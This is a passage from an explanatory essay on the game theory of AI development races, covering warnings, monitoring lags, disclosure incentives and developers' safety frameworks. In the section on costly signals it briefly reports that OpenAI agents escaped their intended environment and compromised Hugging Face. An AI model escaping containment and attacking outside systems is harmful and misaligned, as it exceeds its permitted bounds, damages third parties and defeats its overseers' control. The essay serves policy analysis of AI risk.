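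The severity of the danger still matters. In the formula, doubling the loss to €30 would double the range players could tolerate, to about 32 chips. Cheaper safety measures would also widen it. In the 2012 experiment, uncertainty about the loss made no difference, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was large enough to be worth avoiding. So the experiment doesn't show how players would behave if they thought the catastrophe might be trivial.

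The players in these experiments knew the range from the start, but a real warning arrives after people have settled into a pattern. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a warning that came halfway through. They gave 240 participants in Australia $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared fund. If the fund fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

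In one version, players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three, they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, the researchers unexpectedly told some of these groups that the range had narrowed to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

| What players learned | Average group total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known from the start | $119 | 90% |
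| No warning | $101 | 30% |
| Wide warning ($84 to $156) | $109 | 40% |
| Narrow warning ($108 to $132) | $124 | 70% |

Groups that got the narrow warning gave significantly more in the second half than groups with no warning. The wide warning had no significant effect. The difference between 70% and 30% of groups reaching $120 was not statistically significant either, with only ten groups in each version. Part of the gap may have existed before the warning, because the groups that later got the narrow warning had already been giving about as much as those that knew the threshold. Only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this was just $22 per player.

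Hurlstone and colleagues asked whether a signal could move a group from one equilibrium to another, as escaping a hysteresis trap would require. Their result is mildly encouraging, but the narrow warning helped groups that were already cooperating fairly well, which is easier than stopping a race. Even groups with no warning gave $101, while the researchers calculated that purely self-interested players would give about $11.

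None of these games rewarded players for being ahead. A player who gave less kept some money but didn't take a market from anyone else, so competing AI developers would probably find cooperation harder than these students did. But the students stood to lose only small sums, and people might try harder to avoid a real catastrophe.

A precise warning may also come late. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warning signals for the climate may fail or reduce the uncertainty too little, and that they may arrive when few options are left. An AI developer that waits to find out exactly where the danger begins has the same problem, especially if it keeps racing while it waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the numbers used above and a hazard of 7.5% a year, two firms that raced for a year past the safe level before locating it would no longer find it worthwhile to stop.

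## How knowledge of a rival's progress changes the race

The climate experiments tested signals about the danger. Developers also get signals about their rivals' progress, and these can change a race even when everyone's estimate of the danger stays the same. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly attributes the United States' decision to put speed before safety to uncertainty about German progress.

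One announcement can reveal both a danger and a developer's progress. If a laboratory reports that its new model could help someone design a pathogen, its rival learns that such models are dangerous and that the laboratory already has one. The rival then has a reason to slow down, though the laboratory's progress may also be a reason to hurry.

### Wide gaps and close races

In *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams trade safety for a better chance of winning, Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Suppose there are two teams and both capabilities are public. To overtake the leader, the team behind would have to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap between them. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worth the risk to the other team:

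leader's safety level = gap in capability ÷ enmity

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8. A gap of 0.05 gives 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Weight of skill (μ) | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
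|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability, because a weak team then doesn't know that it needs to gamble. When skill matters a lot, as in the last two rows, disaster is much more likely if capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and can be careful, so disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks when they find that they are evenly matched. When skill matters less, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the first row.

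In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a team's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead. They call the rate of this rise the *decisiveness* of the race. A team that leads by a tenth of a point wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

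With luck included, public knowledge is often the safer option. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give, private knowledge is riskier when decisiveness is below about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. Public knowledge has two opposing effects:

- **The teams may discover a wide gap.** The team behind sees that cutting corners would probably not be enough to win, and the leader can afford more care.
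- **The teams may discover a close race.** Each sees that a small cut in safety could decide the result, and both keep cutting.

Luck weakens the second effect. If a small lead barely improves a team's odds of winning, evenly matched rivals gain little by giving up safety to get ahead, so they become more careful. Teams that know only their own capability respond less to luck. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps taking risks, and luck lets such teams win more often.

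An AI race may involve a good deal of luck. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that developers can make progress through more computing power or better algorithms, but can't be sure in advance what their choices will achieve. The amount of luck can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and the race became more secretive and less careful. If AI followed the same course, publishing each developer's position could calm the race early on and intensify it near the end, when the evidence of danger is likely to be strongest.

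Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no comparable race. False information worsened the race to build long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

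These cases are a weak test of the model, because the researchers chose one example for each combination of secrecy and distance. They also mostly show how fast countries built, not how much safety they gave up. The missile case fits the model poorly, since a country that believes it is far behind should be less inclined to race when progress is public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union never backed up its boasts. If so, a claim about progress may need proof before it makes rivals less inclined to race.

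### How quickly a rival must notice

In those models each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can use information to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. Such checks matter a great deal to AI companies. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

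In Fudenberg and Koh's model from the last section, two firms each choose to race or pace. Pacing can last because a firm that starts racing soon faces a rival that is racing too. The *monitoring lag* is the delay before a developer sees what its rival has built. During that delay, a firm can race secretly and build a lead that its rival never closes, even after the rival starts racing. Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is no longer than a limit, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*.

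The limit is easiest to work out with the same numbers as before: an α of 2, a β of 1, a *g* of 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard λ above the safe capability level. A profit that grows steadily is worth its current amount divided by the discount rate plus the hazard minus the growth rate. This gives three values for each unit of current profit:

- Both firms pace forever: 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4
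- One firm races and its rival responds at once: 1 ÷ (2 + λ)
- One firm races and its rival never notices: 1 ÷ (1.5 + λ)

If the rival notices after a lag L, the value of breaking away is a weighted average of the last two. The weight on an immediate response is e^(−(1.5 + λ)L), which shrinks as the lag grows. Pacing stops being worthwhile when this average rises above 0.4. Setting the two equal gives:

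L* = −ln[0.8 × (2 + λ) × (1 − λ)] ÷ (1.5 + λ)

One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. With these numbers, adding one unit of capability multiplies the firm's profit by about seven if its rival makes no progress. The last two columns of the table treat one unit of time as ten years for illustration, as the last section did.

| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag that pacing survives | Hazard per year | Longest lag in years |
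|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | 5% or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 6% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 8% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 9% | 6.1 |
| 1 or more | No limit | 10% or more | No limit |

As before, pacing can't last below 0.5, however closely firms monitor each other. At 1 or above, a firm has no incentive to break away even if its rival never notices. Between these levels, faster detection can make up for a lower perceived danger. Firms that take three and a half years to notice each other's progress can keep pacing only if they estimate the hazard at 8% a year or more. If they notice within about ten months, an estimate of 6% is enough.

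A warning that raised both firms' estimate of the danger from 6% to 8% would have the same effect as a large improvement in monitoring. This suggests that either stronger evidence of danger or a quicker view of what the rival is doing could make restraint last. But the lags in years depend entirely on the chosen time scale. If one unit of time were one year instead of ten, a hazard of 0.6 would be ten times as high per year, and firms would have to notice what the rival was doing within about a month.

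The result also explains less about how firms start pacing. With any lag, racing together is an equilibrium too, so fast monitoring can support an agreement without bringing one about. Racing remains possible even at high hazards because this part of the paper uses a looser definition of equilibrium than the main theorem.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns nothing and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. This assumption leaves out accidents with models in internal use and the help those models may give with research. If a hidden model could speed up work on the next one, a firm might build a larger secret lead than the formula allows, and its rival would have to notice the lead sooner.

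### When stopping is final

Firms in that model can slow down and speed up again. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that stop can never restart. The hazard also differs, because it comes only from advancing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, competition pushes them no further than the level of capability at which the danger of continuing outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

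If news that a firm has stopped instead reaches its rival after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, the average delay must exceed 15 units of time, while a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit on average. Detection would therefore have to be very slow for delay alone to cause this failure.

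Faster news removes that outcome but creates a *war of attrition*, in which each side waits for the other to give up, though waiting harms both. Each firm would like to stop second, because the second to stop can keep advancing until it hears that its rival has stopped. If news travels fast, it hears soon and gains little by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, the expected overshoot past the sensible stopping point shrinks roughly in line with the average delay in news.

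So far both firms know that the other is willing to stop. The results get worse when each thinks its rival might be a type that never will. In the same example, suppose a firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. This is still enough to make stopping attractive in some cases, because a safe future together is worth about eight times as much as racing. What happens depends on the average delay:

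| Average delay before a firm hears of a stop | Possible outcomes for two willing firms |
|---|---|
| 4 units of time | They stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1 unit | They race forever |
| Half a unit | They can stop, but may still race forever |

Shortening the delay in news about a rival from 4 units to 1 makes things worse. Two firms that plan to stop at the same moment are each tempted to carry on until they see the other stop, in case it never does. Faster news strengthens this temptation by shortening the wait, but if both firms wait, neither stops. An even shorter delay helps because a firm can then risk stopping first, knowing that a willing rival will soon follow. At half a unit, this effect is only just strong enough to help, and by the paper's formula the probability that two willing firms race forever could still be as high as about 97%.

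The value of monitoring therefore depends on how firms are supposed to cooperate. Faster detection never hurts in the reversible model, where a firm uses it to catch a rival that has broken a working agreement. It can hurt when firms must make a single irreversible decision and hardly trust each other. An ordinary pause in training is closer to the reversible case, because a laboratory can resume the work, than cancelling a data centre or dismissing a research team, which is closer to an irreversible decision.

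### Trading knowledge for restraint

A developer that is ahead could also share some of its knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a bargain between two states. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown level of knowledge, the next discovery gives its owner a decisive technology, called transformative AI in the model.

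Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is sure to reach the decisive technology first, and the other state gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without doing the research itself. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state does risky research. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing.

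The size of the gap between the two states affects whether both will agree to the bargain. In one example, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the state behind thinks its chance of winning is good enough to keep racing. With a gap of three or more, the leader feels secure enough to keep its discoveries to itself. In other cases a wide gap doesn't prevent agreement, for instance when ordinary advances bring so little benefit that a state far behind would give up anyway.

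Paying a rival to stay out of the race can fail because the leader's advantage grows while the payments continue. Once the leader is so far ahead that its rival would no longer race, it can stop paying. The rival foresees this and restarts its research while it still has a chance, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal.

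Stafford and Trager also examined cases where one side can't observe the other. If the leader can't detect secret research, the bargain can still hold when the decisive technology is probably many periods away, or when accidents are frequent or harmful enough. In those cases, the rival would expect to lose more from secret research than it would gain from its small chance of winning. If the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead promise to share one at fixed intervals. This also works in some cases, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share. The race then resumes because the rival can't distinguish bad luck from cheating.

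These results come from numerical calculations for particular values, so they show that a bargain is possible, not that it is likely. In each test only one side was unable to check on the other, so it remains unclear whether a deal could survive if neither side could. The state that is behind must also accept losing the main prize, which a government might refuse to do no matter what it got in return.

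Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees of that access after other countries objected to a treaty that only restricted them. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager accept that other factors also limited the spread of these weapons, including protection from military alliances. The treaty also provided for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it is better evidence for combining knowledge sharing with monitoring than for sharing knowledge alone.

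### What to reveal and what to keep back

Developers that have agreed to limit their pace have the most to gain from revealing how fast they are progressing. A company could disclose how capable its unreleased models are and whether it has kept to the agreed limit. Two companies that are already level learn little about their relative position from this, but they find out sooner if one pulls ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's result implies that such disclosure can make restraint possible even when developers perceive less danger.

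Revealing relative positions is riskier when companies have no agreement. News of a wide gap may persuade the company behind to take fewer risks, but news of a close race may lead companies to take more, especially if a small lead is likely to decide it. Announcing only wide gaps wouldn't solve this for long, because competitors would learn that silence meant a close race. But secrecy is also harmful if companies overestimate their rivals' progress, as the US Air Force did.

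The main objection to disclosure is that it also leaks know-how. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two. According to Stafford and Trager, some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. In an AI race, leaked methods could let a company that was far behind catch up.

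This objection is strongest against sharing the methods that made a model more capable. It is weaker against sharing a test score or the amount of computing power a company has used, which show its progress but reveal less about its methods. An embedded evaluator could also examine the details in private and tell competitors only whether the company had kept to its limit. Safety lessons fall in between, because they can prevent a rival from repeating an accident but may also help it build a more capable system.

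Demonstrating that something is possible, even without details of how it was done, can draw in competitors, and it saves them from wondering whether the effort will succeed. A laboratory that warns others about a dangerous capability in its own model unavoidably reveals that someone has already built it.

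## Why a rival may not believe a warning

A warning about a dangerous model can slow a rival only if the rival believes it. According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a race can make warnings look manipulative. The argument has three premises:

1. A laboratory gains when its rival slows down. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the one that carried on while the other stopped for a safety project gained a market position worth 30.
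2. The rival knows this.
3. The rival can't tell a true warning from an invented one.

If all three hold, a sensible rival discounts every warning, true or not. It only has to think that some laboratories would say the same thing without any evidence, even if it doesn't suspect the one that sent the warning.

### When half of all laboratories would lie

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two laboratories have agreed to start safety projects together if the probability of danger passes their joint threshold of 0.19. Before any warning, the probability is 0.1. One laboratory has the alarm from the earlier examples, which detects 80% of dangers but also sounds in 10% of safe cases. When it sounds, that laboratory raises its estimate to 0.47.

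Its rival hears only the claim. Suppose half of all laboratories would claim an alarm whatever their instruments showed, hoping that the rival would start its project while they skipped their own. In 1,000 such cases, rivals would hear these claims:

| Source of the claim | Dangerous models | Safe models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest laboratory, real alarm | 40 | 45 | 0.47 |
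| Dishonest laboratory, real alarm | 40 | 45 | 0.47 |
| Dishonest laboratory, invented alarm | 10 | 405 | 0.02 |
| All claims together | 90 | 495 | 0.15 |

A claim raises the rival's estimate only to 0.15, so no action follows, even when the alarm is real.

A more accurate alarm would hardly help, because dishonest laboratories would still claim alarms about safe models. Even if the alarm never made a mistake, a claim would raise the probability only to 0.18. Checking the claims helps much more. If the rival can expose about 29% of the invented alarms, the remaining claims raise the probability to the threshold, and if it can expose all of them, the probability returns to 0.47. Even a fairly unreliable check could therefore be enough, especially if fear of exposure stops some laboratories from lying.

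Nobody knows what share of real laboratories would raise a false alarm on purpose. In this example, an unchecked claim is convincing enough if that share is below about 35%.

### Warnings that cost nothing to send

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. When the two want different things, the sender in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

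Suppose the severity of a danger is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100. The rival wants to slow down by a percentage equal to the severity, so by 40% if the severity is 40. The laboratory that knows the severity wants the rival to slow by 10 percentage points more. If the rival believed exact figures, the laboratory would report 10 more than the true severity. The rival would learn to subtract 10, the laboratory would then add 20, and soon the rival could learn nothing from the figures.

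But two broad messages can still work. If the laboratory reports a severity below 30, the rival slows by 15%, the middle of that range. If it reports one above 30, the rival slows by 65%. When the severity is exactly 30, the laboratory would like the rival to slow by 40%, which is equally far from both responses. At any lower severity it prefers the smaller response, and at any higher one the larger, so it has no reason to lie. The number of usable messages depends on how far apart the two sides are:

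| Extra slowing the sender wants | Ranges it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0–13, 13–47 and 47–100 |
| 10 points | 0–30 and 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | None |

A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down can convey the least detail about the worst dangers, because the widest range is always at the severe end.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports experiments in which people passed on less information when their interests differed, as the theory predicts, but consistently passed on more than the predicted amount. AI developers may therefore also be somewhat honest with each other, though they have far more to gain from lying than people in an experiment.

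Researchers disagree about how far developers' interests differ. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task) is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A system that powerful could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control.

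A state that sees the race this way has little to gain by tricking its rival into stopping, so its rival has more reason to believe its warnings. But a rival that doubts the danger will probably also doubt that the sender sees the race this way, so the rivals who most need convincing would have the most reason to suspect a trick.

### Evidence that a rival can check

A sender has much less room to mislead if the receiver can check its evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing,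 the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes any omitted fact is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything.

A laboratory that wants to slow its rival gains from showing alarming test results, just as a seller gains from showing that goods are of high quality. If it reports "a score of at least 60" on a test where higher scores are more alarming, the rival should assume the score is exactly 60, because the laboratory would have reported a higher one if it could. If the laboratory says nothing, the rival should assume it has nothing alarming to show. A laboratory with alarming results therefore has a strong reason to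 reveal all its evidence.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and checkable evidence, where a sender can lie but faces a penalty for it. Most AI warnings probably fall into this category. A laboratory could alter its test records, but its staff might notice and tell someone.

Full disclosure also requires evidence that is easy to explain and check. Grossman points out that a doctor can easily name his medical school, but might have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain his research on ulcers. He could more quickly say he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that would be hard to verify. Evidence about an AI model is often more like the ulcer research, because a rival may need the model itself and months of expert work to judge the evidence.

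Disclosure can also harm the discloser in other ways. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, developed a theory of why managers disclose selectively even when they can prove what they say. For an AI developer, the obvious harm is leaked know-how.

Suppose a test scores danger from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and revealing a score hurts a laboratory as much as raising its rival's estimate by 30 points helps it. The laboratory stays silent about any score below 60. A rival that hears nothing estimates 30, the average of the hidden scores, so revealing a 60 would be only just worthwhile. The rival would therefore learn about extreme dangers but would estimate a danger of 55 at only 30.

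### Reasons to hide a danger

A developer may instead want to make a danger look smaller, perhaps to avoid regulation or keep its customers. If a developer reports nothing, a regulator that suspects it of hiding dangers should assume the worst, while a rival that suspects it of exaggerating them should assume there is little to fear. Anyone unsure which motive is stronger can't safely draw either conclusion.

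The regulator also has to know that the developer has a result to report. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can always tell when the salesman is withholding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considers why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one.

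The same doubt could protect an AI developer. Suppose half of all developers have tested their models for some danger, again with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, and each wants its score to look as low as possible. Developers with scores above about 59 then do best to stay silent. The regulator can't tell them from developers that never ran the test, so it treats every silent developer as if it had scored about 59, even one that scored 95. If only one developer in ten had not tested, the cut-off would rise to about 76.

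When testing is voluntary, a developer can conceal a bad result by staying silent, because others may not know whether it ran the test. A developer that expects bad news may also decide not to test. If everyone knew that it had run the test, its silence would count against it. Outside evidence might also encourage disclosure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models firms' disclosures to investors and finds that, contrary to common intuition, public information can lead managers to reveal more of their own. It is uncertain whether independent tests would have the same effect on AI developers.

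A public warning reaches regulators as well as rivals. This could make it more believable than a private one, because a laboratory that invents an alarm to slow its rival may bring a burdensome rule on itself. But the prospect of that rule could deter honest laboratories before it deters dishonest ones. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory with a real alarm is better off by about 23 if both laboratories act, while one that invents an alarm is better off by about 31 if only its rival acts. If each warning led to a rule that left the sender worse off by 25, the honest laboratory would keep quiet and the dishonest one would still lie.

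### Choosing the most alarming results

A laboratory can also mislead its rival with true results. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can account for this if he knows how many facts the salesman chose from.

A rival that doesn't know how many tests a laboratory ran can't tell how strong the evidence in its warning is. Suppose the laboratory shows its rival three alarming results from independent tests, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the laboratory ran only those three tests, the results raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.1 to 0.98. If it ran 30 and showed the three most alarming results, they raise the probability only to 0.16, because a safe model would produce at least three alarming results more than half the time.

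A laboratory whose warning is true can also weaken its case by choosing which results to show. A dangerous model would fail about 24 of those 30 tests, so the complete results would be overwhelming evidence. If the laboratory shows only the three most dramatic results to get attention, it may persuade its rival less than if it had shown them all. Real tests of the same model are rarely independent, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

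*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. It also finds that warnings are as credible as possible only if rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves.

### When only the leader can see the danger

The second finding is a problem for a laboratory far ahead of the others. Such a laboratory will probably be the first to discover a new danger, but its rivals won't yet have a model that could confirm the danger.

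A rival that waits until it can confirm a warning has less time to act on it. Suppose a danger is 12 months away and a safety project takes 5 months. A rival 3 months behind can reproduce the evidence with 9 months left, which is enough time for the project, but a rival 8 months behind would have only 4 months left.

Rivals also have reason to doubt the leader's motive, since the leader would still be ahead if everyone stopped. But a smaller lead isn't clearly better. In several of the race models, developers take the most risks when they know they are evenly matched, so rivals close enough to confirm a warning may also be the most tempted to ignore it.

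The leader could let outsiders examine its model, or it could share the test behind its warning so that a rival could run it on its own models. The rival's weaker models wouldn't show the full danger, but if each new one scored higher than the last, the leader's claim would become more plausible. Sharing the test would work only for dangers that build up gradually.

### Signals that cost something

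A laboratory's warning may be more convincing if the laboratory acts on it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face.

Unlike a statement, a pause like that slows a company down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this idea to the ways developers show that their work benefits society. Rosenstock argues that a promise to behave ethically signals good intent only if developers who make such promises reliably keep them. Signals that take little effort or money are easy to send without changing anything, but those that take a lot may be incompatible with staying competitive.

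In the two-laboratory example, starting a safety project first would be a good signal that a laboratory's alarm is real. If the rival will follow, starting first reduces the expected loss of a laboratory with a real alarm from 47 to 24. It would raise the expected loss of a laboratory whose alarm stayed silent from 2 to about 15, so that laboratory has no reason to pretend.

The rival may believe the signal and still not follow, because it does better if the other laboratory acts alone. The first laboratory would then lose 73. Going first is worthwhile only if the laboratory thinks its rival is more than about 54% likely to follow. The rival must also be able to see that the project is real, and that the laboratory wasn't already going to slow down for another reason, such as a shortage of chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that developers and governments may want technical ways to give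 each other credible evidence that they have limited high-risk work.

Rosenstock warns against assuming that every misleading signal is deliberate. A laboratory can sincerely believe its warning without giving others much reason to believe it.

### The dispute of 2026

In September 2026, people at the leading laboratories issued unusually blunt warnings. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

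A rival has good reasons to be suspicious of a warning. Pachocki's warning came three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which people called a "generational leap", and a warning about a technology's power can also advertise it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

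Audits are one way to check a laboratory's claims, so a company that opposes them gives others less reason to believe its warnings. Bores's criticism doesn't imply that the danger is exaggerated, however. If OpenAI opposed audits to avoid scrutiny, it might just as well be hiding dangers as inventing them. The company may also have sincerely objected to particular bills.

The warnings also included admissions that don't help the companies. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Coxon gave up his job, which suggests that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged that the company didn't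 have such a policy yet.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, objected to a pause for a different reason, saying that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Proof that the laboratories were sincere would not answer his objection, which concerns what a rival would do rather than whether the danger is real.

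## Warning systems in use at AI developers and governments

Rivals and regulators who can't rely on an AI developer's word need tests they can understand and a public record of what the developer promised to do about the results. Leading developers now publish some of both. The idea took shape in 2023, when *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for a tendency to use them harmfully, then use the results to decide on training and release. Google DeepMind, where Shevlane worked, presented the proposal as an early warning system.

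At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the promise but had not published a framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. A developer worried about these eight competitors has no published thresholds of theirs to compare with its own.

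### Levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Its "early warning evaluations" have an alert threshold below each level. But some of the levels became vaguer in 2025, which makes it hard to set a threshold a safe distance below them. For AI that speeds up AI research, the company had given the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, but the next version of its framework mentions only "historical rates", according to Stelling and colleagues.

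OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and promises to halt further development at Critical if its safeguards fall short. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is unusually exact. A model crosses it by producing an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This precision makes the threshold easier to check, but only after months have passed. Three months at that pace would bring fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could confirm the crossing, so the early warning has to come from the High level.

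Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model at the fourth level, although the company expected to reach that level within two years. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped its promise to pause.

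The time between tests matters as much as the threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse cites company rules based on *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. OpenAI was to test at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (an invented rate), the tests would be about 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months apart. In the earlier example, a dangerous ability doubled every 4 months and safeguards took 5 months to prepare. With these gaps, the alert would have to be set at about 22%, 12% and 8% of the dangerous level.

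OpenAI later dropped its fixed testing interval. Stelling and colleagues gave its newer framework 0% for test frequency, compared with 100% for Anthropic, which specified both a time limit and an increase in computing power. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. OpenAI may well test more often than any of these rules require, but outsiders can't work out the longest time a danger might go unnoticed.

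Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff at a hypothetical government-run project report on a regular schedule, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. She also wants a wide gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would stop development, which fits the earlier point that less burdensome measures have lower action thresholds. Google DeepMind mostly uses a single level for each danger, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use several. Having several levels makes it easier to plan a gradual response.

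### What governments test and what developers must report

Public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also do some of the testing (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their study from the research organisation RAND, calls for governments and charities to fund more testing outside the companies. A government institute can confirm a laboratory's alarm without handing the model to a competitor, which would make the alarm easier to believe. But it can only warn about models it gets to see, and some dangers appear before a company has a model ready for outsiders to test.

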